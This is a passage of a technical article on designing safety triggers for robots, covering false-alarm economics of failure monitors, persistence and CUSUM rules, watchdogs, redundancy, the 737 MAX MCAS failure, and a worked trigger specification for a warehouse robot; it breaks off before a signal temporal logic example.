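The OpenVLA version failed 66 of its 481 runs on tasks with altered scenes. If the policy continued, only 14 of those 66 runs contained any recoverable state. If it could either continue or run the scripted recovery, 34 did. In the other 32, neither option worked from any saved state. The median last recoverable state was at step 44 of 220 for continuing and step 64 for the recovery script. In runs where the robot dropped an object, the last state from which it could have recovered by itself typically came 34 steps before the drop, when a person watching might have seen nothing wrong.

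When the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, the script could rescue fewer failing runs than leaving the robot alone. In one set of 51 runs, the script could rescue 43, compared with 50 for leaving the robot alone. In another set of 87, the figures were 41 and 51. In 8 of 20 failures that the researchers replayed more often, the script's chance of success fell and later rose again, so an engineer who finds one state from which the restraint fails cannot assume that it will fail from every later one.

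### The break-even false-alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked whether stopping the robot and resetting the task saves anything overall. They measure all costs in resets and set the running time of a typical successful run at a tenth of a reset. A failed run needs a reset whether or not anyone stops it early, so a correct trip saves only the time the robot would have gone on wasting. A false trip costs a reset and a new attempt. The false-alarm rate at which the two balance is

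f* = p ÷ (1 − p) × d·s ÷ k

where s is the saving from each failure stopped early and k the cost of each false trip.

Their worked example is a monitor that trips when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. With the OpenVLA version, 13.72 percent of runs failed, and the monitor caught 87.9 percent of those failures, at step 133 on average. Failed runs lasted 220 steps, so each correct trip saved an average of 87 steps. A typical successful run takes 97 steps, so one step is equivalent to about 0.00103 resets and the saving s is about 0.090 resets. Each false trip required one reset plus the equivalent of about 0.30 resets to complete the task afresh, minus 0.06 for the running time it cut short, so k is about 1.24. One false trip therefore cancels the benefit of almost 14 correct ones.

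| Per 1,000 runs | Number | Resets gained or lost by each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped early | 121 | +0.090 | +10.8 |
| Successful runs stopped by mistake | 63 | −1.24 | −77.7 |

The savings offset only about nine false trips among the 863 successful runs, a break-even rate of 1.01 percent. The researchers had set the monitor's limit to give a 5 percent false-trip rate on one set of runs, but the rate on new runs was 7.25 percent. Using the monitor required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, false trips would outweigh the savings if they occurred in more than 2.8 to 3.3 percent of successful runs.

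None of the monitors tested on the two full-strength policies clearly saved anything, although they passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing. Stopping every run at step 168, with no sensor, lost almost nothing and did better than the stalled-gripper monitor. A monitor modelled on SAFE did save a little on a weakened policy that failed in 34 percent of runs. When a policy fails more often, a monitor has more to save and fewer good runs to interrupt.

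All of this comes from simulation, where an arm cannot break anything or wear out. All 262 failures in the study were timeouts, in which the robot ran out of steps. The number of elapsed steps alone perfectly separated failed runs from successful ones, so a detector can score well there just by reacting to long runs. *EgoOddball* (2026) found a similar effect in a different setting, where in one comparison a plain clock beat a published failure detector by 0.26 in balanced accuracy, almost entirely by raising fewer false alarms. Evaluations of failure detectors should therefore include a clock for comparison.

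### When a missed trip can injure someone

The 1 percent figure is based only on lost time, so an engineer should not use it for a safety restraint. If some of the failures would injure a person, s must also include the injuries that a correct trip prevents. Suppose a reset costs €10 and an injury costs €100,000, as much as 10,000 resets. With everything else as in the worked example, the break-even rate changes as follows.

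| Detected failures in which the trip prevents an injury | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 18,000 | 7.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 100% |

The monitor that wasted resets in the study would break even if it prevented one injury in about 18,000 detected failures. In the last row, stopping every successful run would be cheaper than running without the monitor. A robot that dangerous needs a different design or a fence, because no trip limit will make it acceptable.

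Only trips that come in time count towards these rows, since an alarm at step 133 cannot prevent an injury at step 60. The rows also hold only if the restraint itself is harmless, which is a fair assumption for a small arm that pauses but a poor one for a humanoid that drops to the floor. Suppose a trip prevents an injury in one of every 10,000 detected failures, but one of every 10,000 false trips causes an injury of the same cost. The break-even rate then falls from 12.3 to 6.8 percent, and the monitor with a real rate of 7.25 percent again does more harm than good.

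The prices are invented and the probabilities are hard to estimate, so the result should not determine how much protection people get. The share of dangerous events that the restraint must catch should be set first. The calculation can then help compare restraints that meet this requirement and show which estimate matters most.

### Waiting for the reading to persist

A designer can reduce false trips by requiring the condition to last. The monitor that Ahmed and colleagues built to explain policy failures raises an alarm only after its score stays above the limit for three frames, so one noisy frame can't trigger it alone.

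If a trigger takes ten readings a second and one in a thousand is falsely high, tripping on a single high reading causes 36 false trips an hour. Requiring three high readings in a row reduces this to about one false trip in 28,000 hours, or three years of continuous running, if the errors are independent. Waiting for the two extra readings delays the trip by 0.2 s, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.32 m.

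Errors are often not independent, because a reflection or a vibrating joint can disturb several readings in a row. If each false reading has an even chance of being followed by another, the trigger with the three-reading rule still trips falsely 4.5 times an hour. An engineer has to record normal operation and measure how long runs of false readings last, because multiplying probabilities from a data sheet won't reveal this.

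The rule also adds more than 0.2 s of delay when the evidence of a real failure is intermittent. If the failure pushes only half the readings over the limit, the first high reading comes after 0.2 s on average, but three in a row take an average of 1.4 s. A rule that uses a window of recent readings, without requiring an unbroken run, tolerates such gaps. *AuraSense* (2021), which tested a robot arm that senses nearby objects with its whole surface, reports that a sliding window greatly improved detection by removing brief misclassifications. A false trip halts that arm only for a moment, so its designers could keep the limit sensitive.

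### Separate limits for stopping and restarting

Some false trips come in bursts. If a robot stops when a person is closer than 1.27 m and restarts as soon as the distance is greater, it will stop and start repeatedly when someone stands at 1.27 m, because the measured distance varies by a few centimetres. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using one limit to trip and another to reset. If the robot stops at 1.27 m but restarts only at 1.40 m, that variation won't restart it while the person stands there. Unlike persistence, hysteresis doesn't delay the stop.

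This makes interruptions longer, because the robot stays still for someone standing at 1.35 m even though it could safely move. It also doesn't prevent the first false trip of each burst. A waiting time before restarting has a similar effect. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), an arm that stopped after a collision waited one second, then continued if the contact had ended. The obstacles were hanging buckets, and sometimes one swung back into the arm and caused a second collision.

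Restarting carries its own risk, as in the earlier example of the factory robot. Fogliazza and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stop. After one, the robot continues once a worker confirms that all is well. The other requires a reset of the whole cell and appeared to be more dangerous. A trigger that is likely to trip falsely should therefore lead to a stop from which the robot can resume its task, wherever the hazard allows.

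### Milder responses to weak evidence

Designers can also accept the false trips and make each one less disruptive. The arm in the bucket experiment decides after every collision whether to stop or carry on. In RESCUE, sending the same alarms to the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced their net loss by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, the results did not show a net gain on the full-strength policies.

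The drawbacks are that a mild response may be too weak when the danger is real, and that engineers must test every response and every transition between them. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest choosing the response by the type of failure. Their detector outputs the three most likely types, and the robot prepares for the riskiest of them. This depends on recognising the type, which the detector did poorly on a real arm with a new task. Its top prediction was only 8 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than always predicting the most common type.

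Uber's test car also had a graded response, but it braked hard when that could prevent a crash and gently when a crash had become certain, even though hard braking would have reduced the impact speed. A graded response should not become weaker as the expected harm grows, unless the stronger action would add to the harm.

### Voting between sensors

With three sensors measuring the same quantity, the trigger can require any two to agree. The table again uses ten readings a second, with one in a thousand falsely high. It also assumes that each sensor detects a real event in 90 percent of readings and that all errors are independent.

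| Condition for a trip | False trips per hour | Real events detected in a single reading |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, used alone | 36 | 90% |
| Any one of three | 108 | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.11 | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.00004 | 72.9% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both false trips and missed trips without adding waiting time. It tolerates one dead sensor, although the remaining two must then agree for the restraint to trip. However, the robot has to carry three sensors, and a shared fault, such as the failure of a common power supply, can cause the vote to fail.

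Voting works only if the sensors are meant to detect the same event. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a detector for erratic movements with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress, and treats an alarm from either as a failure. The paper acknowledges that this increases false alarms in the worst case. But requiring both to agree would be worse, because a robot that moves smoothly while doing the wrong thing triggers only the progress check. Detectors for different events each need their own false-alarm allowance, and the allowances add up.

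### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The three-in-a-row rule treats a reading just over the limit and one far beyond it as equal, and a single low reading wipes out everything before it. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, gives each reading a weight instead. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the theory. The test keeps a running total W and updates it with each reading x:

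W(new) = max( 0, W(old) + log[ f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x) ] )

Here f₀(x) is how likely the reading x is in normal operation, and f₁(x) is how likely it is after the failure. Readings that fit the failure better raise W, and readings that fit normal operation better lower it, but never below zero. The trigger fires when W exceeds a limit b.

Suppose a joint's tracking error averages 2 mm when the joint is healthy and 4 mm when it is failing, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mm in both cases. Each reading of x mm then adds 2(x − 3) to the total, so a typical healthy reading of 2 mm lowers the total by 2, and a typical failing reading of 4 mm raises it by 2.

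To choose b, the engineer decides how many readings the trigger should average between false trips. Setting b to the natural logarithm of that number guarantees an average at least that long. For one false trip in 1,000 hours, at ten readings a second, the number is 36 million and b is 17.4. A single freak reading of 8 mm adds 10 to the total, which is not enough to trip, and healthy readings then bring the total back to zero in about half a second.

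The next table compares CUSUM with two simpler rules, each set to give at most about one false trip per 1,000 hours. The delays are calculated averages for this joint.

| Rule | Error rises from 2 to 4 mm | Error rises from 2 to 7 mm |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 7.4 mm | 5.5 minutes | 0.3 s |
| Three in a row above 4.7 mm | 11 s | 0.3 s |
| CUSUM | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |

For an abrupt, large change, the simple rules are just as good and easier to check. CUSUM's extra complexity is justified when a failure causes a small but lasting change. Its delay grows with the logarithm of the average interval between false trips, so in this example making false trips ten times rarer adds only about 0.12 s. If the engineer knows both distributions and the readings are independent, no other test with the same average interval has a shorter worst-case average delay.

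Robots rarely meet those conditions exactly. A heavier load can raise the normal tracking error to 3.5 mm, and the total then climbs until the trigger trips, even though the joint is healthy. The engineer has to measure f₀ for each load and task, or accept more false trips when the load or task changes. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) develops an adaptive version for groups of robots.

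*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) suggests how much CUSUM might help on messier data. It tested alarms for the point at which a language model starts to make things up. At the same interval between false alarms, adding up the scores with CUSUM brought the alarm 4.5 tokens (word fragments) earlier than a plain limit did. Replacing a simple score with a better one had already brought it 12.9 tokens earlier. If the same holds for robots, a designer troubled by false trips should look for a better signal before refining the rule applied to it.

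For a falling humanoid, even 0.9 s is too long, since a fast kneel in the earlier example was no longer possible after 0.27 s. Reading the sensor a thousand times a second would cut the time for nine readings to 9 ms, but it would also bring back the false trips. Readings one millisecond apart share much of the same noise, so nine of them provide far less evidence than nine spread over a second, yet CUSUM would treat them as independent.

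## Keeping the trigger independent of the robot's controller

A safety system is weaker than it seems if its trigger and the robot's controller share a source of error, just as nine sensor readings are weaker evidence if they share the same noise. Suppose a mobile robot's main computer calculates its speed from a wheel encoder and passes the figure to a trigger that trips at 1.5 m/s. If the encoder slips on its shaft, it may report 1.0 m/s while the robot travels at 2.0 m/s. The controller then drives too fast, and the trigger doesn't fire. If the computer freezes, the trigger may keep receiving the last figure however fast the wheels turn. An intruder who has taken over the computer can send the trigger a false speed.

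A trigger has to work when the controller is wrong, frozen or compromised, so it should depend on the controller as little as possible.

| Shared part | What one fault can do | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Give the controller and the trigger the same wrong reading | Add a sensor for the trigger, or compare the shared one with another source |
| Processor | Stop the controller and the trigger at once | Run the trigger on its own processor, with its own clock and power |
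| Path to the brakes or drives | Block the stop command | Let the trigger remove drive power or apply the brakes directly |
| Stored limits | Change the limit along with the robot's behaviour | Let the controller read the limits but not change them |

Comparing sensors is often cheaper than duplicating them. In the example, a motor encoder would show 2.0 m/s while the wheel encoder showed 1.0 m/s, and the trigger could trip on the difference.

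In a humanoid, the trigger and the controller cannot be completely separate, so designers should list the parts the two share and say what happens if each one fails.

### Making a lost signal cause a trip

In a fail-safe stop circuit, a continuous current holds the brakes open. Pressing the stop button, cutting the wire or losing power interrupts the current, and springs then apply the brakes. A short circuit, however, can keep the line live after the button has opened, so safety controllers send brief test pulses down the line and trip if the pulses don't come back as expected.

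This protects against lost signals but not against wrong ones. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), distinguishes the two in its review of the Boeing 737 MAX. If a sensor's circuit breaks, the aircraft's electronics recognise the fault and stop marking the sensor's readings as valid. If a bird bends the sensor's vane or a workshop miscalibrates the sensor, the readings are wrong but are still marked as valid. Only comparing them with another source can reveal the error.

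When the signal comes from a program instead of a wire, engineers use a watchdog, a timer that trips the restraint unless the program keeps resetting it. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes one for the company's four-legged robot Spot:

1. Configuration: a program tells the robot how many "endpoints" to expect and how long each may stay silent. An endpoint is a program with the authority to stop the robot.
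2. Registration: each endpoint registers with the robot.
3. Check-in: the robot sends each endpoint a number, and the endpoint returns it with every binary digit flipped. For example, the answer to 10110010 is 01001101. The robot then sends a new number.
4. Timeout: a correct answer resets the timer, and a wrong one does not. If an endpoint's timer runs out, the robot turns off its motors.

Because the number changes, a frozen program that repeats its last message cannot reset the timer. But if a separate program looks for people, that program can crash while the answers continue. The program that runs the safety check should therefore send the answer itself, after completing each check.

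The timeout also needs care, since Spot accepts values of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, for one type of endpoint. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s is sent a check-in every 30 ms and trips after 100 ms without one. If the sender fails, the robot trips 70 to 100 ms later and travels up to 0.2 m before then. Three lost messages in a row also cause a trip, and if the network loses one message in a hundred at random, this false trip happens about every 8 hours. A timeout of 130 ms would tolerate three losses and reduce false trips to one in about 35 days, but the robot could travel another 6 cm. Losses in bursts, which are common on wireless networks, would cause more false trips.

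The message itself can also arrive damaged or late. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the old ISO 10218 contained nothing about sending safety data over a network. The new edition concentrates on the "black channel" approach, in which designers assume nothing about the network and put all the checks in the devices at either end. The receiver typically performs these checks:

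| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Damaged data | Recalculate a checksum and compare it with the one in the message |
| Lost, repeated or reordered messages | Check that the message numbers follow one another |
| Delay | Compare the age of the message with a limit |
| Message from the wrong device | Check the sender's identity code |

The receiver trips if a check fails or no valid message arrives in time. An ordinary wireless network can therefore carry a safety signal. If the network is poor, the robot will stop too often, but it should still stop whenever it needs to.

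### When a lost signal must not cut the power

Digit used to fall over when it lost contact with its external safety controller. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that Spot drops if its motors lose power abruptly, and recommends a setting that makes the robot stop and sit down first. For such robots, a lost signal should still trigger the restraint, but the robot must be able to complete it without outside help.

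The response can also come in stages. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example in which Spot logs the loss of contact after 10 seconds, starts to return along its route after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Ten seconds is far too long for a robot to keep walking without supervision, so the company also advises sending short-lived movement commands and renewing them constantly, so that the robot stops if the renewals stop. The automatic return needs its own protection against collisions because the operator may be unable to interrupt it.

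None of this helps if the broken link is inside the robot, between the balance computer and the leg motors. No controller can then sit the robot down, so each motor drive needs its own stored response, such as damping. A specification should therefore state the response to losing each link separately.

The robot should also be unable to start without its watchdog. Older versions of Spot's software would not power the motors until someone had set up the E-Stop service, but since version 3.3 the robot can operate without it. A site that relies on the service has to require it before the robot can start.

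### One channel or two

A channel is a complete chain from sensor to brake. With a single channel, one dangerous fault can disable the restraint until somebody finds the fault, so the channel has to test itself. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that these tests detect.

Suppose a channel has a dangerous fault once every 62 years on average, or 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If tests catch 90 percent of these faults, 1.84 × 10⁻⁷ per hour go undetected. The test equipment can also fail, and the tables in ISO 13849-1 give a higher total of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for this combination of fault rate and test coverage.

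That number now appears in the robot standard. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 by default required a category 3 architecture, which usually meant two channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), written while the revision was still a draft, lists three options for the new edition: PL d with category 3, SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault, or SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. A single channel can qualify under the last option. Doosan's published rates of 3.92 to 3.94 × 10⁻⁷ are below this limit.

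IBF Solutions explains that the standard now sets a default level for each safety function. A protective stop needs PL d or SIL 2, while an emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1. Designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. The EU harmonised the standard on 7 September 2026, so a robot that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

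In the ELE Times article, a committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices supports the change, arguing that modern semiconductors fail less often than older mechanical parts and can test themselves more thoroughly, and that design errors are a bigger concern in complex systems than random hardware faults. A second copy of a channel has the same design errors as the first. The old rule also accepted two channels with only 60 percent diagnostic coverage, but these meet the new limit only if each channel averages at least 43 years between dangerous faults. A well-tested single channel can therefore be more reliable than a poorly tested pair. Analog Devices has a commercial interest in the change, but the arithmetic is still correct.

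If a single channel fails between tests, the restraint is out of action until the next test, whereas a second channel would still stop the robot. With one test a minute, that gap can last most of a minute, so a specification should state the time between tests as well as the coverage. The test also needs a separate way to stop the robot when it finds a fault.

### Faults that sensors share

Adding sensors helps less than it seems to, because some faults affect all of them at once. Take three sensors, any two of which can trip the restraint. Each fails dangerously once per million hours, and 5 percent of those failures come from a shared cause that disables all three. The system fails if two sensors fail separately before the next full test, or if a shared fault occurs:

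Failure rate ≈ 3 · (0.95λ)² · T + 0.05λ

Here λ is the failure rate of one sensor, 10⁻⁶ per hour, and T is the time between full tests, each of which finds and repairs every fault.

| Time between tests | Separate failures (per hour) | Shared faults (per hour) | Part due to shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 68% |
| 1 month | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 96% |
| 1 day | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.9% |

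With monthly tests, the three sensors would fail about 460 times less often than one sensor if they shared no faults, but only 19 times less often if 5 percent of faults were shared. Testing every day instead of every month would barely change the second figure, because tests find a shared fault sooner but do not make it rarer. Halving the proportion of shared faults would almost halve the total failure rate.

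Engineers have to find out what the sensors share, such as a power supply, a mounting bracket, a software library or the workshop that calibrated them. Three identical cameras facing the same low sun may all miss the same person. A camera and a laser scanner are less likely to fail together, although thick steam could still blind both.

### How one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed an airliner's nose down

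The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the nose was high, the aircraft's large engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow, and MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS acted like a safety restraint, though it was not strictly one, because it intervened by itself when the measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passed a limit.

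The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes a Lion Air aircraft whose replacement sensor read 21 degrees too high. On its first flight with that sensor, MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the pilots switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser. The crew of the following flight, on 29 October 2018, did not switch off the motor, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on another 737 MAX, which crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

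Pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control wheel that moved the stabiliser back, but releasing the switch also reset MCAS. Five seconds later, with the sensor still reading high, it pushed the nose down again. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 in that direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the end of its travel. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees of each full activation, the stabiliser would still end up half a degree further nose-down every time. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts an automatic nose-down movement, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active.

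Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees per activation and raised this to 2.5 for low speeds after flight tests. According to KNKT, Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted activations covered only the 0.6-degree case. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each movement. Boeing therefore rated the failure "major" instead of "hazardous", so it did not have to do the analyses that would have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

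The accident had other causes too. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports an investigator's view that the crash needed all nine of the contributing factors, which included poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. Boeing could not control all of those, but it could have designed MCAS to tolerate a bad sensor. The FAA describes how the company changed it:

| Weakness | Revised MCAS | Equivalent for a robot |
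|---|---|---|
| One sensor could activate it | It compares both sensors, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Compare independent measurements, and specify the response if they disagree |
| It activated again after the pilots' correction | It activates once, then not again until the measured angle has fallen below the limit | Re-arm only after the signal has returned to normal |
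| Repeated movements added up | A limit on the total movement leaves the pilots enough control | Limit the total movement as well as each step |

The comparison limit of 5.5 degrees allows for sensor tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. It would have caught the 21-degree error but would miss a 5-degree error.

When the two sensors disagree, the system cannot determine which is right. MCAS then switches itself off because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A robot arm should usually trigger its restraint instead, because it is safe once stopped. For a humanoid, ignoring the disagreement and dropping to the floor may both be unacceptable, so it may be better to slow down during a further check.

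The limits on movement and re-activation apply only to restraints that move the robot, because a stop has to activate every time someone enters the danger area. Suppose an arm pulls back 5 cm whenever it detects contact. If its sensor sticks at a high reading, the arm could keep backing up until it crushes someone behind it. The arm should pull back once and then hold still until the reading returns to normal or a person has checked it.

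### A neural network inside the safety function

A neural network that detects people can miss a worker crouching behind a box even when its hardware has no faults. Such a network is therefore hard to fit into a safety function whose rating is based on equipment failures.

The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics in June 2026, and Agility is building parts of it into Digit's person detection. NVIDIA describes a warehouse version that uses cameras mounted around the site. A neural network finds and tracks people in the images. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data. Another program combines the camera views and discards late results. Simple logic makes the final decision on a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power, clock and connections. If the monitor finds a problem, this logic falls back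 on the robot's onboard safety sensors.

If the design works as NVIDIA says, a crash in the AI software should not disable the decision logic. However, the logic still depends on the network's output. If that output is wrong but shows high confidence that nobody is present, it will appear valid, like the reading from the aircraft's bent vane. The monitor may catch the error if the image is unusual, but a network can also miss a person in a familiar scene. Running two copies of the same network would not help, because both would miss the same person.

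The risk is greatest when the network can switch off other protection. In NVIDIA's main example, a driverless forklift loading a trailer keeps stopping because its onboard sensors wrongly register walls and cargo as obstacles. When the cameras show that the loading area is empty, the system mutes those sensors so the forklift can work at full speed. It restores them when a worker enters. NVIDIA claims this is faster and more reliable than using onboard sensors alone, and says the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept.

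The reliability claim depends on how rarely the network misses someone, and NVIDIA's announcement and technical description give no figure for that. Suppose the network misses one entry in 10,000 and the onboard sensors independently miss one in 100,000. Together they would miss one entry in a billion, but muting the onboard sensors would raise that to one in 10,000. If workers entered ten times an hour while the sensors were muted, the system would miss one every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the highest failure rate allowed for SIL 2. This comparison is only rough, because SIL rates are for equipment failures and most missed workers would not be hit.

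A stricter rule would let the network add stops but never remove them. The forklift would then still move slowly through the trailer, and the site would lose the main benefit of the cameras. One compromise is to mute the onboard sensors only while a conventional device, such as a light curtain across the entrance, also detects nobody entering. Another is to cap the forklift's speed during muting, as MiR does when its robots dock.

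As of the June announcement, the core software was available only through early access, and Digit's person detection did not yet have final certification. NVIDIA runs the laboratory that inspects how customers use Halos. The laboratory has outside accreditation, and independent bodies issue the final certificates, but a buyer should ask those bodies which detection failures they examined.

### Protecting the trigger from unauthorised changes

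An independent trigger gives little protection if anyone can change its limits. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the new sections of the standard, and ELE Times reports that manufacturers must now carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment. For the trigger, the specification should include these requirements:

- Authentication: only authorised people can change the safety settings, and each has a personal login.
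- Physical access: the safety controller, its wiring and its ports are behind a lock.
- Logging: the system records who changed what and when, with the old and new values, and ordinary users cannot edit the record.
- Checking at start-up: the safety controller compares its settings with the approved version and keeps the robot stopped if they differ.

Repairs can also change a trigger. The engineer who fitted the faulty sensor to the Lion Air aircraft did not record the angles from the installation test, so KNKT could not determine whether he had done the test properly. Boeing later showed that the test would have revealed an error as large as this sensor's. After someone replaces a safety sensor on a robot, the robot should stay stopped until the new sensor has passed a test and the measured values are in the log.

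## Writing the trigger specification

Engineers use the trigger specification to build, test and later change the restraint. It has to include the expected sensor readings, which people need when they test a replacement sensor, and an explanation of how engineers arrived at each limit, which people need when they approve a new one. A complete specification has twelve entries for each trigger.

| Entry | What to write |
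|---|---|
| Hazard | Who could get hurt, and how |
| Operating mode | When the trigger is active, and anything that mutes it |
| Measured quantity | What the robot measures, with which sensor and in which unit |
| Trip limit | The value at which the restraint activates |
| Persistence time | How long the value must stay past the limit |
| Response-time budget | The longest time allowed for sensing, deciding and stopping |
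| Restraint | What the robot does when the trigger fires |
| Safe state | The condition the robot must reach and keep |
| Reset rule | Who may clear the trip, from where and after which checks |
| Required PL or SIL | How rarely the function may fail dangerously |
| Behaviour on sensor loss | What the robot does if a reading is missing, late or invalid |
| Test | The procedure, and the result that counts as a pass |

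*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends that engineers be able to trace each requirement through the design and into the finished system. Giving every trigger a number makes this easier. If "T3" appears in the hazard analysis, the software, the test report and the robot's log, an engineer who wants to raise T3's limit can find the hazard it addresses and the test to repeat.

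### A sheet for a warehouse robot with an arm

The robot in this example drives on a wheeled base at up to 1.0 m/s with its arm folded, then parks and picks items from a shelf. The figures are illustrative, and most of the limits come from the earlier worked examples.

| Entry | T1: Separation distance | T2: Arm speed | T3: Unexpected contact | T4: Lost heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The base hits someone in its path | The arm strikes someone at more than 250 mm/s | The arm traps a hand against the shelf | The main computer crashes while the robot is moving |
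| Operating mode | Driving, arm folded | Picking, base parked | Picking, base parked | Driving and picking |
| Measured quantity | Distance to the nearest object ahead, from a laser scanner | Tool speed, from the joint encoders | Force on the gripper, estimated from joint torques | Time since the last valid message from the main computer |
| Trip limit | Below 1.27 m | Above 196 mm/s | Above 40 N | Above 130 ms |
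| Persistence time | Two scans, 30 ms apart | None | None | None beyond the limit |
| Response-time budget | 100 ms to react, 400 ms to brake | 20 ms until the speed stops rising | 40 ms until the arm stops | 130 ms timeout, 40 ms to react, 400 ms to brake |
| Restraint | Category 2 stop | Category 1 stop | Category 2 stop, then one retreat of 30 mm | Category 1 stop, run by the motor drives |
| Safe state | Base at a monitored standstill | Arm at standstill, brakes on, power off | Arm at a monitored standstill, pressing on nobody | Base and arm at standstill, brakes on, power off |
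| Reset rule | Automatic, once nothing has been within 1.40 m for 2 s | Technician at the robot, after finding the cause | Trained worker at the robot, after checking that nobody is trapped | Trained worker at the robot, once messages have been steady for 10 s |
| Required PL | PL d | PL d | PL d | PL d |
| Behaviour on sensor loss | Category 1 stop | Category 1 stop | Category 1 stop, no retreat | A damaged or out-of-order message counts as missing |
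| Test | Put a target in the path at full speed and load. Pass: standstill within 500 ms | Command 300 mm/s. Pass: an external sensor never reads above 250 mm/s | With T2 disabled, drive the gripper into a force gauge at 250 mm/s. Pass: no more than 150 N | Halt the main program at full speed. Pass: standstill within 570 ms |

Listing the triggers together shows where one depends on another. In the earlier clamping example, an arm moving at 100 mm/s had 40 ms to stop, and the force rose by 100 N in that time. This arm can reach 250 mm/s before T2 takes effect, which would add 250 N against tissue of the same stiffness (25 N/mm) and exceed the permitted 150 N. The designer therefore covers the gripper with foam of about 17 N/mm, which lowers the combined stiffness to 10 N/mm and the added force to 100 N. Subtracting this 100 N and another 10 N for errors in the force estimate from the permitted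 150 N leaves a trip limit of 40 N.

The foam has to be thick enough to compress by 9 mm. If someone later removes it to fit the gripper into narrow bins, T3 no longer protects a trapped hand, even though its limit hasn't changed. The sheet should therefore list the foam as a condition of T3.

T3 also needs a definition of "unexpected". In this example, normal picking never presses harder than 20 N, so any estimate above 40 N counts as unexpected.

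T1 does not cover the final approach to a shelf, because the robot must drive closer than 1.27 m to pick from it. That approach needs a separate trigger, such as the low speed cap that MiR uses at charging stations. T4 allows the base to travel 0.37 m after the main computer crashes. T1 still works during that time if its scanner connects directly to the safety controller.

### Replacing "stop if the robot behaves erratically"

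Engineers cannot test whether a robot meets this requirement, because "erratically" has no agreed meaning. They can make it testable by starting from a possible injury, such as the robot swerving out of its lane and hitting someone standing beside it, outside the area that T1 monitors.

The distance to measure is then from the base to the centre of its lane. The lane should come from an approved map in the safety controller, not from the main computer's planned path, which could lead through the person.

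Suppose people may stand no closer than 0.40 m to the side of a robot centred in its lane, and the robot cannot drift sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.

1. Waiting 0.1 s for the reading to persist and taking another 0.1 s to react uses up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 m.
2. Braking evenly for 0.4 s uses up 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.10 m.
3. The error in the measured position is up to 0.05 m.
4. The trip limit is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15 m.

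The requirement becomes: "In automatic driving, if the base is more than 0.15 m from the lane centre for 0.1 s, it must be at a standstill within 0.6 s of first passing that distance." Recordings of normal driving will show whether this is practical. If the robot strays by 0.2 m at every corner, it needs wider lanes or a lower speed.

Like the monitor in a runtime-assurance system, this check works whatever software steers the robot, but it covers less than the old requirement seemed to. It misses a robot spinning on the spot, because the robot stays in the centre of its lane, and it can miss a twitching arm, because the arm may not move the base. Engineers should give each of these behaviours its own trigger or write down why they left it out.

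### Writing a trigger in signal temporal logic

The lane requirement is still ambiguous, because the robot could stop for an instant and drive on. Signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on measured quantities over time, makes such gaps easier to find. A program can check these conditions against a recording.

For T3, the requirement in words might be: "Whenever the force exceeds 50 N, it must stay at or below 150 N for the next 200 ms, and must fall to 30 N or less at some point in that time." In STL:

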